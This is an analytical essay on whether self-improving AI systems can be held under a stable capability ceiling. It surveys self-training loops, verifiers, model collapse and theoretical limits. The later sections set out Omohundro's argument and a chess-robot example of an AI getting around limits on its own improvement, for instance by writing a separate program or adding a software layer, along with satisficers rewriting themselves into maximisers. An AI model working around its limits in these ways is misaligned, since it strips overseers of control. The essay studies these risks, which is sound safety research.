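# Can self-improving AI systems be given a stable ceiling on capability?

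## What a ceiling on capability is and what would make it stable

A self-improving AI system helps make itself or its successors more capable. A capability ceiling is a level of ability that such a system, and any successor it helps make, should not exceed. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by the AI company Anthropic, gives the main reason for wanting a ceiling, which is that people might lose control of systems that can build their own successors.

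The essay divides the company's history into stages. Until 2023 staff wrote the code themselves. Then chatbots supplied short snippets, coding agents began to edit whole files, and today's agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the future stage, called "closing the loop", agents would build and train the models. By May 2026 the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code that went into its production software, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But code is only part of AI research. As Chen, Wang and Qu point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, the essay still leaves people to choose which problems matter.

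### How a language model is made, and how it can help to improve itself

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next piece of an enormous body of text, and a computer adjusts the weights to make the right prediction more likely. The pretraining loss is the average error that remains. Developers measure the computing work this takes, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

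Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model makes many attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes the patterns in the high-scoring attempts more common. If a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, nobody has to grade by hand. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) credits this kind of training with many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics. He also warns that strength on checkable tasks does not imply progress in the other abilities a system would need to improve itself.

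A bare model only turns text into text. Developers make it act by running it in a loop with tools. Chen and colleagues call the result an agent, and they call everything around the model the harness (instructions, tools, memory and rules for when to stop). The evaluator is whatever judges the quality of an output, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a second model or a person. When an evaluator sorts good output from bad inside a training loop, it acts as a verifier.

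The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a small, well-documented example of an agent that modifies its own harness. It is named after a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are out of reach in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses trial and error instead. It began with one coding agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another that could view or replace only whole files. In each round, the procedure picks an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a feature and writes it into its own code. The new version is tested on 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it does well enough, and up to 200 if it ranks near the top. Any version that still runs and can still edit code joins the archive.

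After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents make requested changes to existing software, compared with 20.0% at the start. It had given itself an editor that showed selected lines and replaced selected strings, and it had learned to make several attempts and pick the best, but the underlying model never changed. In a comparison run, Zhang and colleagues had the original agent write every revision, and the gains tapered off quickly. Some of the progress therefore came from better agents being better at making agents. This is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, where each improvement speeds up or enables the next, though it was on a modest scale, and one run took about two weeks.

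Self-modification, in which a system edits its own code or tools, is one of three ways a system can take part in its own improvement. Some agents do this in the middle of a task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which rebuilds its tools while solving a software problem.

A self-training loop works on the weights instead. The model generates its own data, tasks or rewards, trains on them, and repeats.

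The remaining route is automated AI research, in which AI systems design, train and test other AI systems. Chen and colleagues highlight A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the whole post-training stage of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds over several weeks. It worked without human intervention, though people had set its objective and the range of things it could try. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87. The coding agent could in principle also train its own model. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their models' training scripts, but left this out because training is expensive.

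### Where the idea comes from

The worry that such a loop might run away goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good specified neither a stopping point nor a rate of improvement. Whether each step gets harder than the last is a question for models of growth. Good wanted the machine built early because he thought human survival depended on it. He also called it the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition Vernor Vinge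 later quoted in *Technological Singularity*.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, took up the proviso in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He distinguished shaping what an AI wants from limiting what it can do. John Danaher's summary of the chapter, carried by the think tank IEET, describes Bostrom's four ways of limiting what it can do. Boxing cuts the system off from the world. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that cooperating is in its interest. Stunting handicaps the system with slow hardware, little memory or narrow data. Tripwires shut a project down when a test shows, for example, that an ability has come close to a threshold. Bostrom saw a dilemma in stunting, because too much would leave just another dumb piece of software and too little would let the system overcome the handicap. He also doubted that narrow data would be a reliable limit, since a system that saw only facts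 about peptide chemistry might still infer a good deal about everything else.

### Ceilings, speed limits and gates

Bostrom's list mixes measures that do different things. Slow hardware by itself is a speed limit. If the coding agent's owners allowed it one rewrite a week, it would reach the same level of capability, only later. A gate lets growth continue once a condition is met, such as a reviewer approving each new version. A ceiling would be a rule that no version may run if it solves more than, say, half of the tasks, with no date or condition that ends the rule.

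In practice the three overlap. A gate works as a ceiling for as long as nobody knows how to meet its condition. A cap on compute may look like a ceiling at first but turn out to be a speed limit if researchers find ways to do more with the same compute. The Next Web reported that Anthropic wants the world to have a verifiable global pause ready. Such a pause could be any of the three, depending on what would end it.

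Ceilings also differ in where they come from, and some are inherent in the method. Zhang and colleagues concede that the underlying model's abilities limit their agent, because changing an editor does not change the model that uses it. For systems that learn without outside input, Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, names three requirements: feedback that stays in line with what the observer wants, broad enough experience, and sufficient resources. If the first two hold, he argues, only resources set the limit. An inherent ceiling of this kind would therefore last only as long as the feedback or the breadth of experience fell short.

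Developers build other ceilings into the system. The coding agent could not alter the procedure that chose parents and kept the archive, and its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, cut off any run that exceeded a time limit. Others come from outside the system, such as a law, a supplier's refusal to sell more chips, or a compute governor, which is a rule or hardware device that limits how much computing may go into AI.

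The distinction between these is not entirely firm. The frozen model was an inherent limit for the agent, because no edit the agent could make would change the model, but the researchers had chosen to freeze it for budget reasons.

### Bounded and open-ended improvement

Whether a loop has an inherent ceiling depends heavily on its evaluator. This is the basis for the central distinction in Chen and colleagues' survey, between bounded self-refinement and open-ended self-improvement. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, and it converges. Open-ended self-improvement changes both the system and the criteria or machinery by which it improves. It has no fixed external standard, and in principle it need not converge. Nearly all the papers they surveyed study the bounded kind, usually with a person auditing the results. The Darwin Gödel Machine is also bounded,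 because its benchmark stayed the same.

An experiment in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much the evaluator matters. It compared two searches for a better coding agent, both on the same frozen model, GPT-6 Astra. One search used a fixed evaluator. In the other, an AI code reviewer graded the agent's work alongside the ordinary tests, and the reviewer improved from one phase to the next. After the same amount of search, the two had done about equally well. The search with the fixed evaluator then found nothing better for the rest of its run, and its best agent passed 75.0% of tasks held back for a final check. The other search kept improving and reached 82.1%. The fixed evaluator was therefore at least partly responsible for a plateau that could have been mistaken for the model's limit. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the gap was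 much smaller, 71.7% against 69.9%.

Even this system was only partly open-ended. The reviewer did not change within a phase, and a challenger could replace it only by outperforming it on a fixed set of code changes already labelled as accepted or rejected. Neither the agents nor the reviewers could change those labels. Iacob and colleagues suspect that benchmark labels alone may limit how good a reviewer can get, so they also gave new reviewers credit for rejecting work that earlier reviewers had wrongly accepted.

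Bounded loops give some reason to hope that self-improvement will level off without intervention. But the level at which a loop with a fixed evaluator settles depends on the evaluator, the model and the search, and it may be well above what anyone would have chosen.

### Three tests of stability

A ceiling is stable if it still holds after the system changes itself, after methods improve, and when the people who maintain it would gain by lifting it. A ceiling can meet one of these conditions and fail the others.

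The self-modification test is whether the ceiling survives the system's own changes to its code, weights, tools or rules for accepting changes. The simplest way for a limit to fail is for the system to have write access to it. Chen and colleagues report an argument that controls must be outside an agent's running software, because whatever influences the agent can also reach any control inside it, and the agent can then modify that control. The coding agent's time limits and selection procedure were outside it, and Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the agents it produced. This is mild reassurance at best, because an agent that fails half its programming tasks poses little challenge to such controls. The test also applies to successors, because a limit that binds only the original system does not limit what its successors can do.

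Nobody can cap capability directly, so a ceiling has to cap a measurable proxy, such as FLOP, chips or a score on a set of tests. A ceiling passes the better-methods test if capability stays down when methods improve and the capped quantity does not change. Algorithmic progress, which means reaching the same capability with less compute, is the standard threat, but improvements to the harness are a threat too. The coding agent went from 20.0% to 50.0% with no new training. A cap on training compute would have missed this gain, although a cap on all computing work would have counted the two-week search.

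The improved harness also raised scores with other models. Zhang and colleagues measured 19.0% for the original harness and 59.5% for the evolved one when both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 23.0% and 33.0% when both used OpenAI's o3-mini. Scores have kept rising since, and *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a self-improving agent at 78.3% on a 60-task version of the benchmark. That agent used a newer model, so its higher score is not due to the harness alone.

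A ceiling passes the incentive test if it holds even when a company, a government or a research group would profit from raising it. According to IEET's summary, Bostrom expected trouble here because developers whose tripwires keep interrupting them may lose patience and undermine the whole arrangement. Work on self-improving coding agents provides a harmless example of a limit being loosened for gain. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues kept the measure of success fixed and suggested that future work could let the tasks evolve. About a year later, Iacob and colleagues made the evaluator part of the search and got a better agent. Nobody had promised to keep the measure fixed, but loosening it would have offered the same gain if it had been a safety commitment.

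Rivals make this test harder to pass, because even if one developer keeps a ceiling, someone less careful can still build a more capable system. *Superintelligence 13*, a 2014 reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, raises this objection against capability control in general. The guide likens such methods to slowing down AI research, which helps in the short term while people look for something better. On that view, a ceiling that fails the incentive test after five years is still useful if people spent those years looking for a better method.

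## Whether self-training loops stop improving by themselves

Many self-training loops stop improving by themselves, often within a few rounds, but developers can often get them improving again with a better verifier. If the loops always levelled off at a harmless capability, nobody would have to impose a ceiling or resist the temptation to lift it.

### One round, step by step

In each round, the model generates many attempts at a set of problems, a verifier checks the attempts, a program discards the ones that fail, and the model retrains on the rest.

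Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability 0.3, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, 30 are right, and the verifier accepts 27 of them. It also accepts 14 of the 70 wrong ones. Right answers therefore make up 27 of the 41 accepted answers, or 66%. If the model retrained on the accepted answers gives right and wrong answers in that proportion, its chance of solving the problem rises from 0.3 to 0.66. Another round raises it to 0.90.

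In general, let p be the probability of a right answer, a the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers, and b the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Write p′ for the probability after one round. Then

p′ / (1 − p′) = (a / b) × p / (1 − p)

Each round multiplies the odds of success by a/b, which is 4.5 in the example. If a verifier accepts 40% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, a/b is two thirds, and the same model's probability of success would fall from 0.3 to 0.22 in one round.

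This rule assumes that the new model reproduces the distribution of the accepted answers, which Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a high-fidelity update in *Mind the Gap*. They calculate that each round raises the model's accuracy by at least as much as filtering raises the accuracy of the set of answers, minus any error introduced by retraining. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites work that uses the same two acceptance rates to show when an imperfect verifier is good enough for training to reach the best possible accuracy.

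Under this rule, any verifier with a greater than b would eventually bring p to 1 if a and b stayed fixed. Real loops stall because b rises as the easily spotted mistakes disappear, leaving those the verifier cannot distinguish from right answers. Suppose that of 100 attempts, 30 are right, 60 are wrong in a way the verifier always catches, and 10 are wrong in a way it accepts as often as the right ones. One round raises success to 30 out of 40, or 75%. After that a/b is 1, and further rounds change nothing. The verifier therefore sets the ceiling, and a better one raises it. If the verifier also caught five of those ten, the same model would settle at 86%.

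Wrong answers do more damage when the verifier accepts them more often than right ones. If a model starts with 30 right answers for every wrong one, but the verifier accepts the wrong answer twice as often, the ratio of right to wrong halves each round, and after five rounds the wrong answer is more common. This reweighting doesn't help with a problem the model never solves, because multiplying a zero probability leaves it at zero. The model can only make progress on such a problem through what it learns from other problems.

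### When a model judges its own work

The easiest verifier to obtain is the model itself. Self-verification could help if recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, and Song and colleagues measured how far this is true. Their generation-verification gap is the accuracy of a model's answers after filtering minus the accuracy before. They took models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families that had only been pretrained, sampled 128 answers to each problem and had a model judge each answer once.

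On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every judging method, even though they could solve some of the problems. Larger models had a positive gap, most reliably when the judge explained its reasoning before giving a score.

The kind of task mattered too. On 3,610 trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41.45% correctly, and filtering added at best 0.28 percentage points. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either has the fact or lacks it, so checking adds little. The same model solved only 8.82% of four-by-four sudoku puzzles, but filtering added 16.99 points. If all the puzzles were equally hard, that gain would correspond to an a/b of about 3.6. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2.09% and gained nothing. Sudoku solutions are easy to check in principle, but a model still needs enough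 skill to check them.

Song and colleagues retrained four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, over several rounds on answers that the models themselves had approved. The gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds, at a similar pace for every model size. When the models labelled answers as correct or incorrect without reasoning first, the gap disappeared after one round. Part of the early gain in the two smaller models came only from learning to put their answers in the required format.

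The researchers also counted how many problems a model solved at least once in k attempts, a measure called pass@k. The score rose from round to round for small k but fell for large k. The models had become more reliable on problems they already solved fairly often, but had lost some right answers they used to find only occasionally. Song and colleagues suspect that the judge failed to recognise these rare answers. In terms of the odds rule, a was smaller than b on those problems, so each round made the right answer rarer.

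These plateaus reflect the judge more than any limit to self-training. When Song and colleagues kept the generating model fixed and changed the judge, the gap grew with the judge's pretraining compute. Combining judging methods also increased the gap. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, the best single method gave a gap of 2.51 points, and accepting only answers that passed all three methods gave 3.65. Even majority voting can serve as a judge. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that a model's most frequent answer was right more often than a single answer on three test sets, which leaves a gap for training to use.

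The models in the 2024 experiments are now old, so the level at which they stalled is mostly of historical interest. Chen and colleagues' survey includes newer work such as Self-Verified Distillation (2026), which starts from questions without answers and filters the model's solutions by prompting the model to check them. It improved results in mathematics, science and coding with no outside teacher or tools. Another 2026 method also trains the verifier. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether this removes the circularity of a model judging itself or only moves it elsewhere.

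The Mirror Loop, a study that Chen and colleagues also describe, provides some direct evidence of what outside checking adds. Models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information per round fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had. A single verification step in the third round was enough to raise the amount of new information again.

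### Whether training adds anything the model could not already do

Pass@k is also central to a dispute over whether reinforcement learning (RL) can teach a model to solve new problems. In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models trained by RL on checkable problems with their base models. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but given enough attempts, the base models solved more of the problems. On this view, RL makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, and the base model is the ceiling. ProRL, another 2025 study, trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. It reported that the trained model solved some problems that the base model failed however many attempts it made.

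The two findings are easier to reconcile than they appear. Yue and colleagues' result is what the odds rule predicts if training works on each problem separately, because such training can raise a small p but not a p of zero. ProRL's result would require something more, such as combining skills from different problems. However, it is very hard to show that p is exactly zero. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of failing all of 1,000 attempts, and would then appear unable to solve it.

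This distinction matters less for a capability ceiling than the dispute suggests. An ability that appears once in 10,000 attempts has little practical use. Seven rounds with the verifier from the first example would make it appear in more than half of attempts, provided the loop ran enough attempts to find the first few successes. A limit set by what the base model can *ever* do may therefore be far above what anyone has seen it do.

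Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study of when later training brings out abilities latent in the base model and when it does not. They also report a class of procedures that models can carry out but cannot learn from worked examples. That kind of limit comes from the model's architecture, so more rounds of self-training would not remove it, although a different architecture might.

### Proof checkers, tests and self-play

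Chen and colleagues rank verifiers by how far a developer can trust them. Proof checkers rank highest because they never accept an invalid proof. Software tests and benchmarks come next because they are reliable but incomplete: a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Trained judges rank lower still, and the model's own confidence or consistency ranks lowest. Across the papers in the survey, researchers have generally demonstrated stronger self-improvement with higher-ranked verifiers, though Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law.

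With a proof checker, b is zero and every accepted proof is correct. The verifier then no longer limits accuracy, and the remaining limit is whether the model ever finds a proof. With verifiers lower in the ranking, too much optimisation can make the output worse. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 study of reward models, which are trained to predict human approval. As training optimised for a reward model's score, the true quality of the output rose and then fell. Rewarding a model for confidence has a similar flaw, because it gives extra weight to mistakes the model is sure about.

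Chen and colleagues mention a 2026 method that improved code generation by training a model on samples of its own code, with no verifier, teacher or RL. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that everything depends on the verifier. However, the sampling cut off the less likely continuations, so the model's own probabilities may have served as a weak filter. It is still unclear where such gains stop.

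A loop with a fixed set of problems will eventually exhaust them, even if its verifier is perfect. Self-play is meant to remove this limit by having the model write its own problems. Absolute Zero and R-Zero, both from 2025, begin with a base model and no human-written tasks. In R-Zero, one copy of the model, the Challenger, learns to set problems near the limit of what another copy, the Solver, can do, so the problems get harder as the Solver improves. A later system, Agent0, extends the approach to tasks that require tools. According to Chen and colleagues, this kind of self-play works remarkably well where a program can check the results, as in formal theorem proving.

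A self-training loop stalls when it runs out of useful problems or when the reward no longer tracks correctness. Models that set problems tend to settle on the narrow band that earns a reward, which leaves the Solver little to learn from. Chen and colleagues call this diversity collapse. They also describe a 2026 stability study, which found that self-play needs control over what enters the training set and a reward tied to something real. If either is missing, self-play usually collapses. One attempted remedy is to train several populations of models that set and judge problems for each other, so that no model judges its own work.

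SPIN, an older self-play method, does have a mathematical ceiling. It trains a model against its own previous version, and Chen and colleagues note that this provably converges to the distribution of the training data, so the model stops improving once its output matches that data. But the ceiling comes from using a fixed set of examples as the target, and a developer who wanted to go further would choose another target.

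The same is true of the fixed programming tests that steer the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Red Queen Gödel Machine got past the plateau reached with a fixed evaluator by adding a code reviewer that could improve.

### Collapse, and how developers avoid it

Some loops get worse instead of levelling off. The best-known evidence is in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). Chen and colleagues summarise it as showing that models that train repeatedly on their own output lose the rare parts of the original distribution and then degenerate. This process, called model collapse, differs from the diversity collapse of self-play, where the range of tasks shrinks.

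Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, isolate one cause with a simple calculation. They assume that each generation of a model learns the frequencies of outcomes from N samples of the previous generation's output. An outcome missing from the sample cannot reappear in later generations. If diversity is measured as the probability that two random draws differ, each generation loses on average 1/N of the remaining diversity. With 100 samples per generation, about 37% of the original diversity is left after 100 generations. The process doesn't favor better outcomes over worse ones, so the changes are only accumulated noise.

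Shumailov and colleagues' finding prompted an obvious reply, which is that nobody has to throw away the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when synthetic data accumulated alongside real data instead of replacing it. Whether a little real data is enough remains contested:

- *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) cites evidence that even a small reserve of real data can stabilise training.
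- *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse.
- *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small, fixed shares of real data are insufficient, and that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

The findings conflict partly because the procedures differ. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that the outcome depends not only on repetition but also on how good the first model is, how much real data the loop retains and how the sample size changes. Avoiding collapse does not guarantee improvement. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can end up worse than one trained purely on real data.

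*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) argues that a perfect verifier could stabilise repeated training. But a verifier built from one organisation's limited data keeps only what resembles that data, so the selection itself removes diversity. If developers use filtered synthetic data to make up for scarce data, the filter is likely to have the same gaps as the data they already have.

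Training can fail even when the verifier is sound. Chen and colleagues studied RL on programming tasks, using a program to check whether each answer was correct. The success rate on first attempts climbed and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to near zero. Two standard techniques for limiting how far training changes a model did not prevent the collapse. Under the odds rule, the success rate should have risen steadily, so presumably the retraining did not reproduce the accepted answers faithfully.

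None of this provides a dependable ceiling. A collapsed model is useless to its owner, who has good reason to keep old data, add a better verifier or restore a version saved before the collapse. Chen and colleagues conclude that purely closed loops degrade, but that no practical system has to be purely closed. Nobody has yet established how much outside information is enough to prevent degradation.

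### What the theoretical limits assume

Several theoretical results suggest a firmer limit, but each applies only under particular assumptions. Access to tools, experiments or proof checkers can change the conclusion considerably.

Schaul's three requirements concern a closed system, one that receives no information from outside once it starts. An observer outside the system decides what counts as good performance, but the agent never sees that judgement and learns from a substitute within the system, such as a reward function. This makes aligned feedback a demanding requirement, because RL can't correct the feedback it uses to improve the agent's behaviour. Broad experience is a separate requirement, because even a perfect reward doesn't help if the agent never tries the behaviour that would earn it.

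Schaul gives the example of a hypothetical closed system for mathematics, which contains an agent, a proof checker and a collection of unproved statements. The agent gets a reward for each new proof, and it may also propose intermediate results and build on the ones it proves. The observer is waiting for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was an open problem when Schaul wrote. The body of proved mathematics keeps growing even though no new human knowledge enters. Schaul admits that the proof checker avoids most of the difficulty with feedback, and that broader domains have nothing as reliable. He wrote a position paper, so he argues for what should happen in principle but does not demonstrate it.

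Zenil and colleagues are more sceptical. They first consider a model trained only to match its predecessor's output. At best it becomes an exact copy, so imitation alone gives no direction for improvement. They then add a fixed outside source, which supplies a share α of the new model's distribution in each round. The current model supplies the rest, so each round multiplies the remaining difference from the source by 1 − α.

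In the version that Chen and colleagues cite, Zenil claimed that a loop must degenerate if the outside share shrinks towards zero, but he withdrew this claim in the revised paper. In the simple model, the original difference shrinks towards zero if the outside shares add up to an unlimited total, and otherwise some of it remains. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total is unlimited, and by round 99 the share has fallen to 1% and only 1% of the difference remains. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their total is finite and half the difference is never removed. When each generation learns from a limited sample, the sample also has to grow fast enough to keep random errors small.

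Even in the successful case, the model only comes to match its outside source. To surpass that source, a loop needs a way to recognise something better. Zenil and colleagues accept that this can come from a proof checker, an experiment, a program's running time or the rules of a game. A system for playing Go can generate all its own games without being closed in the relevant sense, because the rules determine who wins. Zenil and colleagues argue that self-improvement needs "symbolic model synthesis", by which they mean building and testing explicit programs, equations or other models of how something works. A neural network that does this would qualify, and they grant that developers have incorporated such methods into current frontier systems, including Fable and Astra.

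Zenil and colleagues also discuss the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that processing data cannot add information about the world that the data did not already contain. This limits a loop that receives no new observations, but it doesn't measure how much of the existing information the system can already use. A large number fully determines its factors, for example, but finding them may take an enormous amount of computing. More computing can therefore make a system much more capable without violating the theorem. Running an experiment goes further because it adds new information.

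*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves a different kind of limit, on which problems a self-improving system could solve even with unlimited time and memory. The system can change its solver, its evaluator and even its procedure for improving itself. As long as it makes every change by ordinary computation, it can solve only problems that were computable with the resources it started with. An ordinary digital system therefore cannot develop, for example, a method that determines for every possible program whether that program will eventually stop.

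The limit is so high that it hardly constrains anything people worry about. Perfect chess is computable, and so is any other task that a program could complete given enough time. Chen and colleagues read an earlier version of the result as a challenge to the idea that internal revision could produce a qualitative jump in capability, but Lu states that the theorem places "no quantitative upper bound on practical improvement". Lu's example is an agent that stores more and more answers to a problem and so becomes faster at an ever larger range of questions, without leaving its class. Giving such an agent a proof checker could make it far more useful, but would not move it into a higher class.

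*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) models how fast capability grows. Suppose a measure of capability, I, grows at the rate a·Iᵖ, where a is the strength of the feedback and p describes how much faster progress becomes as capability rises (these are not the a and p of the odds rule). If p is greater than 1, I reaches infinity after a finite time, I₀^(1−p) / (a(p − 1)), where I₀ is its starting level. With I₀ = 1, a = 0.5 per year and p = 1.5, that takes four years. If p is 1 or less and a stays bounded, I never becomes infinite in a finite time.

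Better algorithms can raise *p*, and so can access to more compute, data and energy as capability grows. Limits on power, cooling and bandwidth can keep *a* bounded, but in this framework this bound rules out a runaway only when the remaining feedback is no more than proportional. Jafari and colleagues suggest estimating *p* from records of real progress, though they concede that the choice of capability measure is a limitation. A value of *p* that held in the past also might not hold once AI systems do more of the research.

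Ruling out a runaway is much weaker than establishing a ceiling. With the same starting level and the same a, setting p to 1 gives exponential growth, and capability reaches 7.4 times its starting level after four years. With p at 0.5, improvement becomes harder as capability rises, and capability reaches only 4 times its starting level in that time. But it is still rising after a century, when it has reached 676 times its starting level.

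## Whether a system that can rewrite itself would keep its limit

Self-training loops cannot be relied on to stop by themselves, so a developer might build a limit into the system. The limit could be code that blocks further upgrades, a penalty in the system's goal, or a restriction on the kinds of model the system may turn itself into. The self-modification test applies to all of these, because the system subject to the limit may also be able to change it.

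### The argument that built-in limits fail

The best-known argument against such limits comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. For a capability ceiling, the argument goes like this:

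1. The system pursues a goal, which means that it takes whichever actions it predicts will best achieve that goal.
2. More ability helps with almost any goal.
3. The system can change itself or build other systems.
4. It will therefore remove or work around any limit that its goal does not itself favour.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, uses a chess-playing robot to illustrate how a system could get around restrictions on improving itself. If the robot makes its algorithms more efficient, it will play better for the rest of its existence, so the change is worth a lot of effort. If its designers block access to its machine code, Omohundro expects the robot to treat the barrier as another problem to solve on the way to winning games. If they instead give it an aversion to editing its own code, it could write a separate program to do the improved calculations,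 or add a layer of software on top of its code and edit only that layer.

### Whether the system has the right kind of goal

Omohundro expects goal-directed behaviour because of a theorem from economics. The theorem implies that an agent can lose resources for nothing if its choices don't fit any utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could pay to travel in circles forever. Omohundro argues that a self-improving system would look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them.

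Having a utility function hardly restricts a system's behaviour. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that any fixed way of behaving maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns the highest value whenever the latest action matches that behaviour. A program that switches itself off at a certain level of ability maximises a function of this kind. The argument against built-in limits therefore applies only to a system that has a goal about results in the world and pursues it for long enough to benefit from an upgrade. Consistent preferences alone are not enough. Whether a particular AI system has such a goal is an empirical question.

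A system could also lose its limit without having any such goal. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its code because the procedure it runs in requires edits. If a limit were in the editable code and deleting it raised the score, selection would favour versions that had deleted it.

### Systems that settle for good enough

The claim that more ability helps with almost any goal looks weakest for modest goals. A satisficer is an agent that stops looking for better options once its expected utility reaches a target. For example, if it values each paperclip equally and has a target of nine expected paperclips, it can stop once it is 90% sure it has made ten. It has no apparent need to become more capable after that.

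Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that this modesty would not survive self-modification. Let U be the agent's utility and E its expected value. Then

E(U, if some agent maximises U) ≥ E(U, if some agent satisfices U)

because a maximiser always picks the option with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. If the satisficer's task is complicated and rewriting itself is easy, the simplest way to reach the target may be to become a maximiser and let the maximiser do the task.

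A commenter on the post gave an example. A satisficer with a target of nine paperclips enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, it can take nine or refuse them and get ten. A satisficer would take the nine, so its expected winnings are (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below its target. A maximiser would refuse the nine, so its expected winnings are (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Before the toss, the satisficer can therefore reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser.

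Other commenters objected that an agent which chose its whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the nine and would not need to rewrite itself. Armstrong replied that such an agent would already be behaving like a maximiser. That is true in the game show, where only one strategy is good enough. When several strategies reach the target, the inequality shows only that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to a satisficer, and which acceptable option it takes depends on something else. This is still a problem for a ceiling, because the definition of a satisficer does not rule out the dangerous option of becoming a maximiser.

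Attempts to repair the definition run into other problems. Armstrong considered requiring that expected utility never fall below the target in future, but a system could meet this by blinding itself as soon as it reached the target, so that it never received bad news. Another suggestion was to cap the utility function, so that paperclips beyond the ninth add no utility. This removes some reckless choices. The original satisficer would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten, while the capped version would reject it as almost worthless. But the capped version still maximises a bounded quantity. It can always become a little more certain that nine paperclips exist, and more ability helps it check. A satisficer might also build a helper to gather resources, and the helper could carry on after the satisficer had stopped.

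Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2016, addresses how to choose among acceptable actions, which satisficing leaves open. It starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in the same position. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so for any measure of harm, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

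Suppose a person in the same position would build an unrestrained successor in one decision in a million. With q at 1%, the quantilizer would do so in at most one decision in 10,000, but over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance that it builds at least one could be as high as 63%.

The bound covers harm done by successors, but it doesn't require them to be quantilizers. This is a serious weakness in automated AI research, where building a more capable system is an ordinary action. If 2% of the actions in the base distribution built one, then with q at 1% the bound on the chance of building one would be 200%, which rules out nothing. A quantilizer is therefore a better candidate for limiting how hard a system optimizes for a task than for limiting what its successors can do.

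### Agents that keep their goals

Even a system that has the right kind of goal and can remove a limit might leave it in place, depending on how it evaluates changes to itself. Everitt and colleagues model three designs for an agent that can replace its decision rule or utility function at any moment. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by whatever utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but predicts its future actions as though rewriting itself would not affect them. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it correctly predicts how a rewritten version would act.

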